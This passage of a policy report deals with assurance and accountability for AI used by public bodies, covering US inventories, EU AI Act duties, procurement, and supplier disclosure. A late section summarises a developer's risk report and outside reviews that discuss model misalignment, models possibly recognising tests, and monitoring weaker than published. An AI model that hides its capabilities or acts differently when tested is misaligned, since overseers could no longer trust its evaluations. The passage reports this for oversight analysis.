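| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs has the best record here, given how many systems it had to deal with. Some of them help doctors read breast and colon examinations. Its four withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect. But the agencies wrote these entries themselves, and a completed field doesn't show how good the testing was.

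An agency that classifies none of its AI uses as high-impact meets the deadline without doing any work. A few agencies had no high-impact uses to report, including the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms. By September, the agency's inspector general was calling for better classification of high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

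Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It had also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. In October, however, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, still fell short of the administration's minimal transparency standards.

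Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that none of the compliance plans agencies had published by autumn 2025 disclosed one. By April 2026 the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. Homeland Security could grant much broader waivers, because its new internal policy lets the chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

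### How systems end up in the wrong category

Classification fails when the team that wants a system can lower its level by describing it differently. The benefits agency could present its flagging system as three separate tools: one scores each claim, one sorts the claims by score, and one sends a standard letter to whoever is at the top. No single tool would sound like it makes a decision about benefits, even though the three together stop someone's payments.

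M-25-21 leaves room for this by accepting that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself. Homeland Security has used a similar argument for a Palantir tool called Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department classed the tool as not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". But enforcement officers can use an address in a standard format to find the person who lives there.

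Agencies more often describe an output as advisory. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, in most cases because the AI only supported a decision. The phrase "a principal basis" makes this easier because it can be read narrowly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the department had done so in an earlier inventory, and that an output can be *a* principal basis if it is an important factor but not the main one. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office has since taken a similar position, advising that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, although pre-employment screening is on M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses.

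Some agencies simply relabel their systems. ICE's licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, but in the July inventory the agency moved it back to "pilot" and deleted the entries about its safeguards. The border agency downgraded a travellers' identity app without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already published. Relabelling is not always an evasion. The Energy Department may well have been right that an office assistant like Copilot isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But readers can't judge a downgrade if the agency doesn't explain it.

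Canada's rules handle all three problems better than the American ones do. The Government of Canada's guide covers any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while making a decision, and any intermediate step in a series. It also covers pilots whose outputs affect real clients. However, the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency.

The most reliable test is to follow what happens to a person after the system produces its output. At the benefits agency, payments stop before a caseworker opens the file, so the system's flag is the only basis for the pause, whatever the agency calls it. If payments continued until a caseworker found a problem, the agency could fairly say the risk was lower.

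Someone outside the project also needs the power to reject a classification. M-25-21 gives this power to the chief AI officer, who can raise a system's level at any time. But the same officer must promote AI adoption across the agency, which could make it harder to judge classifications impartially.

### The complaint that low-risk tools get too much checking

Many officials have the opposite worry, that AI projects face too much assurance. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) makes this case using public documents and about 20 interviews with officials, regulators, vendors and experts in ten countries. An Australian official counted 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. A German official complained of governing very basic tools "to within an inch of their lives". In one case a system was rated medium risk under a national framework but high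 risk under the agency's own, so it had to go through a much slower process. Interviewees also described useful projects that teams had dropped because approval looked too hard.

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) advises governments on adopting AI, so it earns more when they adopt more. The vendors it interviewed have the same interest. This is a reason for caution about BCG's estimate that generative AI could be worth $1.75 trillion a year to governments by 2033. Twenty interviews also can't establish how often over-checking happens or how many of the abandoned projects would have worked.

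The complaint is still believable, and the American inventories support it. Until April, the Energy Department put general office assistants in the same category as facial recognition, and the Labor Department's only high-impact use was a tool for protecting people's privacy. Vague thresholds can lead a nervous official to put a drafting tool in the top category, or a confident one to leave an enforcement tool out of it.

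BCG recommends quicker sorting, with worked examples for each risk level. New South Wales has tried this, replacing a process that could take about 40 hours with a first assessment that takes under 30 minutes, followed by a deeper review where needed. This approach seems right, but the examples need care. BCG would class an internal tool that recommends the next step in a case as medium risk, provided a human makes the final decision and carries it out. The same distinction allowed Homeland Security to set aside 46 systems, and it does little to account for a caseworker who agrees with every recommendation.

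A half-hour assessment could work for the benefits agency if its first question were whether the output can change what happens to a particular person. A tool that drafts staff training materials, like DWP's, would pass in minutes. The flagging system would go to full review, and its owners would have to explain why a flag should stop anyone's payment.

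## Dividing the duties so that none is left unowned

When a public body decides that a system needs full review, it must also decide who will review it. At the invented benefits agency, the supplier, the IT department, the lawyers and the caseworkers each know something different about the flagging system. Unless the agency divides the work explicitly, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the parts they can't see.

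### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who had no part in the mistake, and blaming the whole organisation does not distinguish the people who caused the harm from those who only worked nearby.

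He preferred to judge individuals, holding an official responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. By this standard, an official who removes a legal warning from a Cabinet paper, as happened with Robodebt, is not less responsible just because a minister could have asked where it went.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safety locks, cryptic error messages and the manufacturer's poor response to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum worried that when a failure has this many causes, people conclude that nobody has to answer for it. She also criticised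 treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software firms own their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe AI systems that depend on a chain of separate firms, each passing data to the next. A firm usually knows its immediate suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon".

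Suppose the agency's supplier uses another firm's language model to read claimants' letters. If that firm updates its model overnight, the agency could flag different people the next morning, even though neither the agency nor its supplier has changed anything. The model's developer may not know that a benefits agency is using it.

### A table of duties

For each assurance claim about the system, the agency can record five things: which post answers for it, who supplies the evidence, who checks that evidence, who may challenge the claim, and what event reopens it. The person in that post doesn't have to do the tests, but has to explain the result and act on it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, suggests a similar but shorter record that names the responsible assessor and the triggers for further action. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves scrutiny.

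To find the assurance claims, staff can follow one benefits claim from the day it arrives. Poole (2026), a deputy head of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gave similar advice to the chairs of government audit committees. She said that checking can no longer follow only the organisation chart, and has to trace the work from the source of the data to the point where the system acts. A first draft of the agency's table might look like this:

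| Assurance claim | Answers for it | Supplies evidence | Checks evidence | May challenge | Reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law allows the agency to pause a payment because of a flag | Chief executive | Agency's lawyers | Outside lawyer | Claimants, in court | A change in the law or in what a flag triggers |
| Over the next year the system will flag fewer than one in ten correct claims | Head of claims | Agency's statisticians; supplier | Internal audit | Claimants' organisations | A worse result in any quarter; a new software version |
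| The false positive rate for disabled claimants is at most one percentage point above the rate for others | | Supplier | | Claimants; equality regulator | |
| A caseworker opens every flagged file within ten working days | Head of claims; head of fraud; IT director | Case-management records | Internal audit | Claimants; caseworkers | Any file that waits longer |
| The version in use is the version the agency tested | IT director | Supplier | Internal audit | Caseworkers who notice odd flags | Any update, including to a model the supplier buys in |
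| The agency can retrieve the data, score and version behind any flag for two years | Records manager | Supplier; IT department | Audit office, by sample | Claimants who appeal | A missing record; a new hosting firm |
| Staff can switch the system off within a day without delaying payments | Chief operating officer | IT department, from a rehearsal | Internal audit | Caseworkers; audit office | A failed rehearsal; a new contract |

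The third row has three empty cells. The supplier has said that it tests for bias, so the agency's equality team has treated bias as a technical matter and the IT department has treated it as a policy matter. Nobody would notice this gap in conversation, because everyone could truthfully say that someone was dealing with bias. To complete the table, the agency has to choose a person, who will probably then ask what the supplier tested.

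In the fourth row, the head of fraud decides which files need a specialist, the head of claims runs the caseworkers and the IT director controls the queue. If files wait two months, each can blame the other two. The agency could make the head of claims answer for the whole wait, but only if that person can move staff and change the queue. Otherwise the agency should give the duty to the manager all three report to, or split the claim into three shorter ones.

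A few other faults are easy to spot. If the supplier appeared under both "supplies evidence" and "checks evidence", it would be checking its own evidence. If the chief executive's name filled the second column, that would probably mean nobody had thought about who could do the job. Someone also needs to watch for each event in the last column. The IT director can't respond to a change in another firm's model unless the supplier has agreed to report it, and that agreement belongs in the contract.

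The table can't show whether anyone has time to do the work. Poole warns that business cases often cover the licence, installation and first training but not monitoring, maintenance or retiring the system. A manager will struggle to perform a duty that has no budget. Poole also cites an audit of the Australian Taxation Office, whose arrangements for governing AI were more mature than most agencies' but only partly effective. The benefits agency's internal auditors should therefore check that each claim has a named owner and ask to see its last test.

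### South Wales Police and the equality duty

The gaps in the third row resemble those in a real case. From 2017, South Wales Police used live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged this in court. He believed the cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had acted unlawfully.

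One ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to give proper consideration to eliminating discrimination. The software came from the Japanese firm NEC. An NEC witness said the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and covered a wide range of ethnic groups, but the firm would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The judges said this refusal might be understandable but did not help the police, because the equality duty was "non-delegable". The force had to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased by race or sex.

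The force pointed out that an officer always looked at a match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this was not enough to meet the duty, and noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The judges had no clear evidence that it was, but they found against the force because it had not done enough to find out.

The force had some figures on the people the software matched, but it deleted everyone else's data almost immediately. Without knowing the race and sex of all the people the cameras had scanned, it could not work out whether the false positive rate differed between groups. Keeping the data would have been a poor remedy, because deleting it protected people's privacy. A controlled trial with volunteers avoids the problem.

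South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned such a trial from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which published the results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a match threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The laboratory didn't need NEC's training data to find this out, so a supplier's secrecy makes the equality duty harder, but not impossible, to perform.

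The court also found that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. NEC could not have fixed either problem by improving its software.

The benefits agency should therefore fill in the third row itself. Its chief executive could answer for the claim, its statisticians could compare the flags on disabled and other claimants, and an outside specialist could check their work. The supplier would still be expected to provide its own test results, and if it refused, the agency would have a reason to test more or not to use the system.

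### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

British equality law leaves the final duty with the public body. The EU AI Act divides the work between the provider, which has to build and document a compliant high-risk system, and the deployer, which has to use it properly. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. If the invented agency were in the EU, it would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and give human oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support;
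- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority about serious incidents;
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or help make them.

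Six months is short for a benefits agency, since some Robodebt victims were still disputing their debts years later. The duty also covers only logs the agency controls, which may not include those on the supplier's servers. The supplier must keep those only for as long as the Act or the contract requires. The sixth row of the agency's table therefore makes one person responsible for retrieving the logs, wherever they are.

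The European Commission's *Article 49* divides registration between the provider and the public authority that uses the system. The provider registers itself and the system in an EU database, and the authority then registers itself and its use of the system. If the authority finds that the provider hasn't registered, the authority must not use the system. The public will be able to read most entries for benefits systems. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so someone like Bridges would not be able to find the police's entry.

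These duties fall on organisations. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act doesn't require companies to appoint an AI officer. A provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but the Act doesn't require this of deployers. An agency could therefore carry out every duty in Article 26 without deciding which of its managers is responsible for the result.

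The 2026 amendments to the Act leave a similar gap on bias. They let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and the deployers follow strict safeguards. This could help the agency check its false positive rates. But the permission explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, so the agency would need another reason to do so, such as its own table or national equality law.

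### How a public body becomes a provider

A public body is a provider from the start if it develops a system, or pays a firm to develop one, and puts it into service under its own name. The definition of a provider, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, includes public authorities. A department that commissions a flagging system from a contractor could therefore have to do the conformity assessment itself, even if none of its staff can write code.

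The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways to become a provider later. The benefits agency would become one if it put its own brand on a high-risk system it had bought, though a contract can leave the work with the supplier. It would also become one if it substantially modified the system, perhaps by retraining it on its own claims. The third way is to change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The agency could do this by using a general-purpose chatbot, bought for drafting letters, to score claims for fraud.

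The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must cooperate with the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The July 2026 amendments specified these three forms of help and allowed fines for not giving them.

However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's developer said so in its terms of use, the agency would have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to perform them. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers what information and access they will give, but a firm that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement. The agency should read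 the terms before it uses an existing tool for a new purpose.

It is less clear when a modification becomes substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on this question and on the division of duties along the supply chain. Until the guidelines appear, an agency that plans to retrain a system should first agree with the supplier which of them will count as the provider afterwards.

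### When the EU duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. For the high-risk uses the Act lists, including benefits and policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A third date matters especially to public bodies. The Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The invented agency already has its flagging system, so it could have until then. Because the EU counts from the first sale of a given type and model, the supplier could also sell the unchanged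 system to other agencies after December 2027 and use the later deadline. An agency might put off a useful improvement because a significant change would make the duties apply sooner.

The start date for registration is unclear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty, Article 49, is in Section 5. Read alone, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the ban on public authorities using unregistered systems don't start until December 2027. The most workable reading is that an agency has nothing to register before then.

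Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair criticism where the benefits agency's main duties are concerned, since the amendments postpone them without changing them. The new rules on what an original provider must hand over are a real improvement, but they help only an agency that has become a provider and whose supplier has not opted out.

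### Britain puts the duty on the using body

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its rules for public bodies are spread across guidance, policies and general law. Yorke compared 19 documents from UK government and public bodies with 18 from EU institutions, all current in October 2026. For each requirement or expectation in these documents, the study recorded who held the duty, how binding it was and the consequences of not meeting it.

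| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the outputs? | The body using the tool, even if it bought the tool | The deployer for its use; the provider for the system's conformity |
| Who chooses the measures and pass mark? | The using body, within its legal duties | The provider |
| Who stops a risky system? | Guidance covers pausing, but binding rules don't | The deployer must suspend it; authorities can order its withdrawal |
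| What information comes with a bought tool? | The transparency template lets bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf tools | Instructions must state accuracy levels and how the provider measured them |
| What follows a failed check? | Documents seldom specify this | Member States decide on fines for public bodies |

The British approach puts the duty on the organisation that knows the claimants and makes the decisions. The agency would choose and defend the "one in ten" limit in its table. But it might have to do so with little information from the supplier, and no binding rule would make it stop using the system if the limit were exceeded. One UK testing framework gives, only as an illustration, a pass mark that requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A system that stops payments could meet that mark with nearly one in five sampled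 outputs unacceptable.

The EU approach gives the supplier duties of its own. It also lets the supplier choose how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough, without seeing the agency's claims. Neither set of documents consistently requires an organisation to justify these choices to anyone outside it.

Yorke's comparison has limits. The study covers what documents ask for, not what public bodies do, and it leaves out the national guidance of EU member states, where many duties on benefits agencies would appear. Yorke used AI tools to help code the passages and checked every entry, but the paper reports no measure of whether a second person would have coded them the same way. Some of the contrast comes from comparing a binding EU regulation with mostly non-binding British guidance. British public bodies can also have strict legal duties that no AI guidance created, as the Bridges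 judgment shows.

### One answerable official or shared responsibility

Some would rather make one senior official answer for everything. The best reason is that an official who knows they will have to explain a failure has a strong motive to ask questions while there is still time. Claimants and members of parliament also know whom to ask. In Britain, the most senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister insists on spending that the official considers irregular, improper, poor value or unworkable, the official must ask for a written direction, which the department normally publishes. A similar rule for AI would make it harder to lose a legal warning between two drafts of a Cabinet paper.

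The best argument for sharing responsibility is that no single official knows or controls enough. The chief executive of the benefits agency can't retrain the supplier's model, and may not be able to tell whether a test was any good. If the chief executive alone has to answer, the supplier has less reason to cooperate and everyone else can stop worrying. Thompson also warned that publicly taking responsibility may be a ritual that has no consequences for the leader and ends the search for anyone else at fault. A single official can also fail, as Kathryn Campbell's apparent silence about the misleading Robodebt proposal suggests.

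Shared duties can fail even when everyone does their part. The supplier could meet the pass mark it chose for its tests, the agency could follow the instructions, and caseworkers could open every file on the ninth day. Thousands of people with correct claims might still go without money for nearly two weeks, and it would have been no one's job to ask whether finding the extra errors justified the delay.

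The agency therefore needs one official who is accountable for the decision to rely on the system as a whole and has the power to switch it off. The separate owners in the table should remain, and the supplier should keep its own legal duties, because the official depends on their evidence. Outside advice doesn't change who is accountable. Australia's new AI Review Committee advises agencies on their most sensitive uses before they go live, but Poole told the audit chairs that its advice is non-binding and leaves accountability with the agency.

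British transparency records name an accountable role instead of a person, which keeps the record correct when staff change jobs. The agency should also keep a dated list of who held each post, so that an official who approved the system can still be questioned after changing jobs. At least one of the people who check the evidence should report to someone other than the official who answers for it. Otherwise a chief executive who wants the system to continue could ask for a more favourable check.

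## Obtaining evidence from developers and suppliers

The invented benefits agency relies on the supplier for evidence in four of the seven rows of its table of duties. The supplier has the most reason to provide this evidence before the agency signs, while other firms are still competing for the contract. Afterwards, if the contract doesn't mention the evidence, the supplier can refuse to provide it or charge extra.

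### What to settle before signing

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for US federal agencies that buy AI. This Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-22, is the purchasing companion to M-25-21. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out to tender since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them, but not to national security systems.

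The table lists what the benefits agency should settle and what the American rules offer on each point.

| What to settle | Why the agency needs it | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The supplier may have built the system for another benefit or another country | Agencies tell bidders, when practicable, if a use may be high-impact, and should get enough information for an impact assessment |
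| Test data and results | A score means little if nobody knows whose cases produced it | The contract must describe the supplier's testing procedures |
| Known failures | The agency can start testing where other customers had trouble | No separate term; agencies should look for limitations during demonstrations |
| Models from other firms | The supplier may not control a change to a model it rents | Agencies can favour bidders that name their subcontractors |
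| Version changes | A test result applies only to the version tested | Encourages agencies to make new versions meet performance standards before release |
| Access to logs | The agency cannot explain an old flag without them | Nothing specific |
| Audit rights | The agency's own checks need access and the supplier's time | The supplier must give both |
| Incident notice | Another customer may discover a fault first | Nothing specific |
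| Exit terms | A supplier can ignore a customer that cannot leave | The contract must reduce lock-in, for example by making data portable |

The strictest rules concern testing. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use data it has chosen, which should resemble its real cases and stay hidden from the supplier. A supplier that had last year's benefits claims and the correct answers could adjust the system to get those claims right, and the test would no longer show how the system handles new ones. Hiding the data is difficult when the system runs on the supplier's servers, because the agency has to send claims there to test it. M-25-22 therefore asks agencies to consider building a test environment on their own networks.

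An agency can also let the supplier do the testing, as long as the agency monitors it closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract must not stop officials from sharing the supplier's methods and results within the agency. This requirement doesn't cover sharing with an audit office, a court or a claimant's lawyer, so the benefits agency should name its overseers in the contract's sharing clause.

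The memorandum also permanently bars suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available models, unless the agency explicitly agrees. The ban protects claimants, who sent in their medical letters to get a benefit and had no say in any other use. It also protects later tests, because the agency's old claims, if used for training, may contain the test answers.

The agency has to write its own terms on logs and incidents. It commits in its table of duties to keeping records of every flag for two years, so the supplier should keep them for at least that long and hand them over in a readable form if the contract ends early. The terms also need to set a deadline for reporting incidents, because the agency handles more than 8,000 claims a month, and all of those claims would be exposed to a fault found elsewhere if the supplier waited a month to report it.

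The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, revised in March 2025, are a useful starting point for drafting these terms. The version for high-risk systems covers record-keeping and audits, and it requires the supplier to help the public body explain how the system contributed to an individual decision. The agency would need that help when a claimant asked why it had paused a payment.

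Contracts need firmer wording on version changes than the American rules offer. In his memorandum, Vought only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. If the supplier rents a language model from another firm, the agency's contract with the supplier doesn't bind that firm, so the supplier has to obtain a matching promise from it. If the supplier can't, the agency should find out before signing.

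Two details in the memorandum could leave a system outside these terms. First, it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, although one bought mainly for its AI would probably be covered. A summarising tool added by an update to the agency's existing office software might therefore not be scrutinised as a purchase. Second, a footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than M-25-21's "a principal basis". The footnote adopts M-25-21's meaning, so the broader wording should prevail, but a supplier could still quote the narrower version.

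### What suppliers disclose when asked

American state and local governments have tried asking every supplier the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, testing and governance. More than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

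Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. The rubric gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure. It measures how much a supplier disclosed, so a detailed account of a bad system could score 3.

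Suppliers were most forthcoming about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". It could have told the buyer what the images showed and where they came from in about 10 more words.

Twenty-one of the 39 suppliers gave no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the suppliers that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

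The benefits agency would learn very little about a flagging system from its accuracy figure. Only 2% of the agency's claims contain a serious error or fraud, so a system that never flagged a claim would be 98% accurate. The agency needs the false positive rate and the number of missed cases, with a description of the claims the supplier used to measure them.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the thin answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and many suppliers treat them as advertising. Some fear competitors will read them. One supplier complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning anyone can request government documents under freedom of information laws. Others could not answer because they had built their products on another firm's model and had never seen its training data.

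A supplier that rents its model from a developer may not have the information an agency wants, and pressing it harder won't help. The agency then needs answers from the developer, or it should accept that it is buying something partly unknown and test accordingly. A supplier that has the information but worries about competitors might let agency staff or an outside expert inspect sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement, as far as public records law allows.

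Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer learns little from this, but it prompts useful questions about who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist in one city said a supplier had answered openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products on FactSheets alone, and governments to combine FactSheets with audits, pilots and tests.

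That seems sensible for a first meeting, but the study didn't follow purchases to see whether vague FactSheets led to better disclosures later, so the evidence for dialogue is mostly what participants said about it. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them good access but may have made them more sympathetic to its main tool. A friendly supplier can change its staff or owner, so the agency should copy any answer it relies on into the contract, where a false answer has consequences.

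### When the public body can change only the outputs

If the agency finds that its system wrongly flags disabled claimants too often and the supplier won't retrain it, the agency could still adjust the results, perhaps by requiring a higher score before flagging a disabled claimant. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such adjustments work, using records from a public college in Ontario.

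The college had bought software that predicts which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. The researchers could not experiment on that software, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records and then treated it as locked, as if a supplier controlled it. They set aside 42,138 of the 168,550 student records to test six published methods for making outputs fairer.

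Before any of these adjustments, the replica flagged about 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. Two of the methods widened this gap of 16 percentage points to 20 or 21. The researchers' implementation of both methods treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the replica already flagged them less often. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students who went unflagged rose from 56% to 77%.

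A third method almost eliminated the difference in how often the replica wrongly flagged men and women who went on to succeed. It correctly did not flag more than 99% of each group. However, it achieved this by flagging far fewer students overall, and the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the measure on the dashboard improves while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

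A fourth method equalised the groups by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The remaining two methods changed few predictions.

These numbers don't describe any supplier's product, because the researchers could not check whether their replica made the same predictions as the college's system. The assumption about group size was also part of their adaptation. When they instead treated the group with more flags as disadvantaged, one of the two methods narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other method changed nothing.

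The study also didn't test any method that alters the model itself, so it can't show how much better a college with full access would have done. Even with full access, no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when groups have different underlying rates of success.

The results are still a good reason for the benefits agency not to rely on adjusting outputs. A higher threshold for disabled claimants would reduce their false positives but leave more errors in their claims undiscovered, including underpayments. The contract should oblige the supplier to investigate and correct an unacceptable difference, which M-25-22 encourages but doesn't require. The agency should check false positives and missed cases for each group before accepting any correction, whoever makes it.

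### What a developer's safety report can tell a public body

Large AI developers publish reports on the risks of their own models, and a supplier may offer one as evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report is organised much like an assurance case. It makes numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways in which they could be wrong. One is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make the test results less reliable.

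The report concentrates on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It doesn't cover errors such as a model inventing a detail while summarising a claimant's medical letter. It covers models only up to 15 July 2026, so a public body that buys a later model needs more recent evidence.

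The benefits agency could use such a report if it were considering an agent that updates claimants' records, because the report describes how the developer looks for hidden misbehaviour. The report would be almost no help with the flagging system, because a model could be entirely safe in Anthropic's sense and still flag the wrong people.

Outside readers can check some of what a developer reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of that section on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect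 a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues could also compare the public and internal versions of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A public body with only the published version could not have known this. However, they could not examine the records behind the internal report, so they could judge only whether the evidence in it supported Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

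METR got much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Outside reviewers can therefore disagree publicly with a developer that gives them access.

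Greater access brought more secrecy about the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

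Public bodies could copy that last arrangement. The benefits agency's contract could let the supplier remove trade secrets from a published review, provided the reviewer could say that material had been removed and how much it mattered. One agency probably has too little bargaining power to get this from a major developer, but a central purchasing office might be able to get it for the whole government.

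### When a developer restricts government use

Developers also set conditions on how customers may use their models, which led to a serious dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose.

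When the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the armed forces and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

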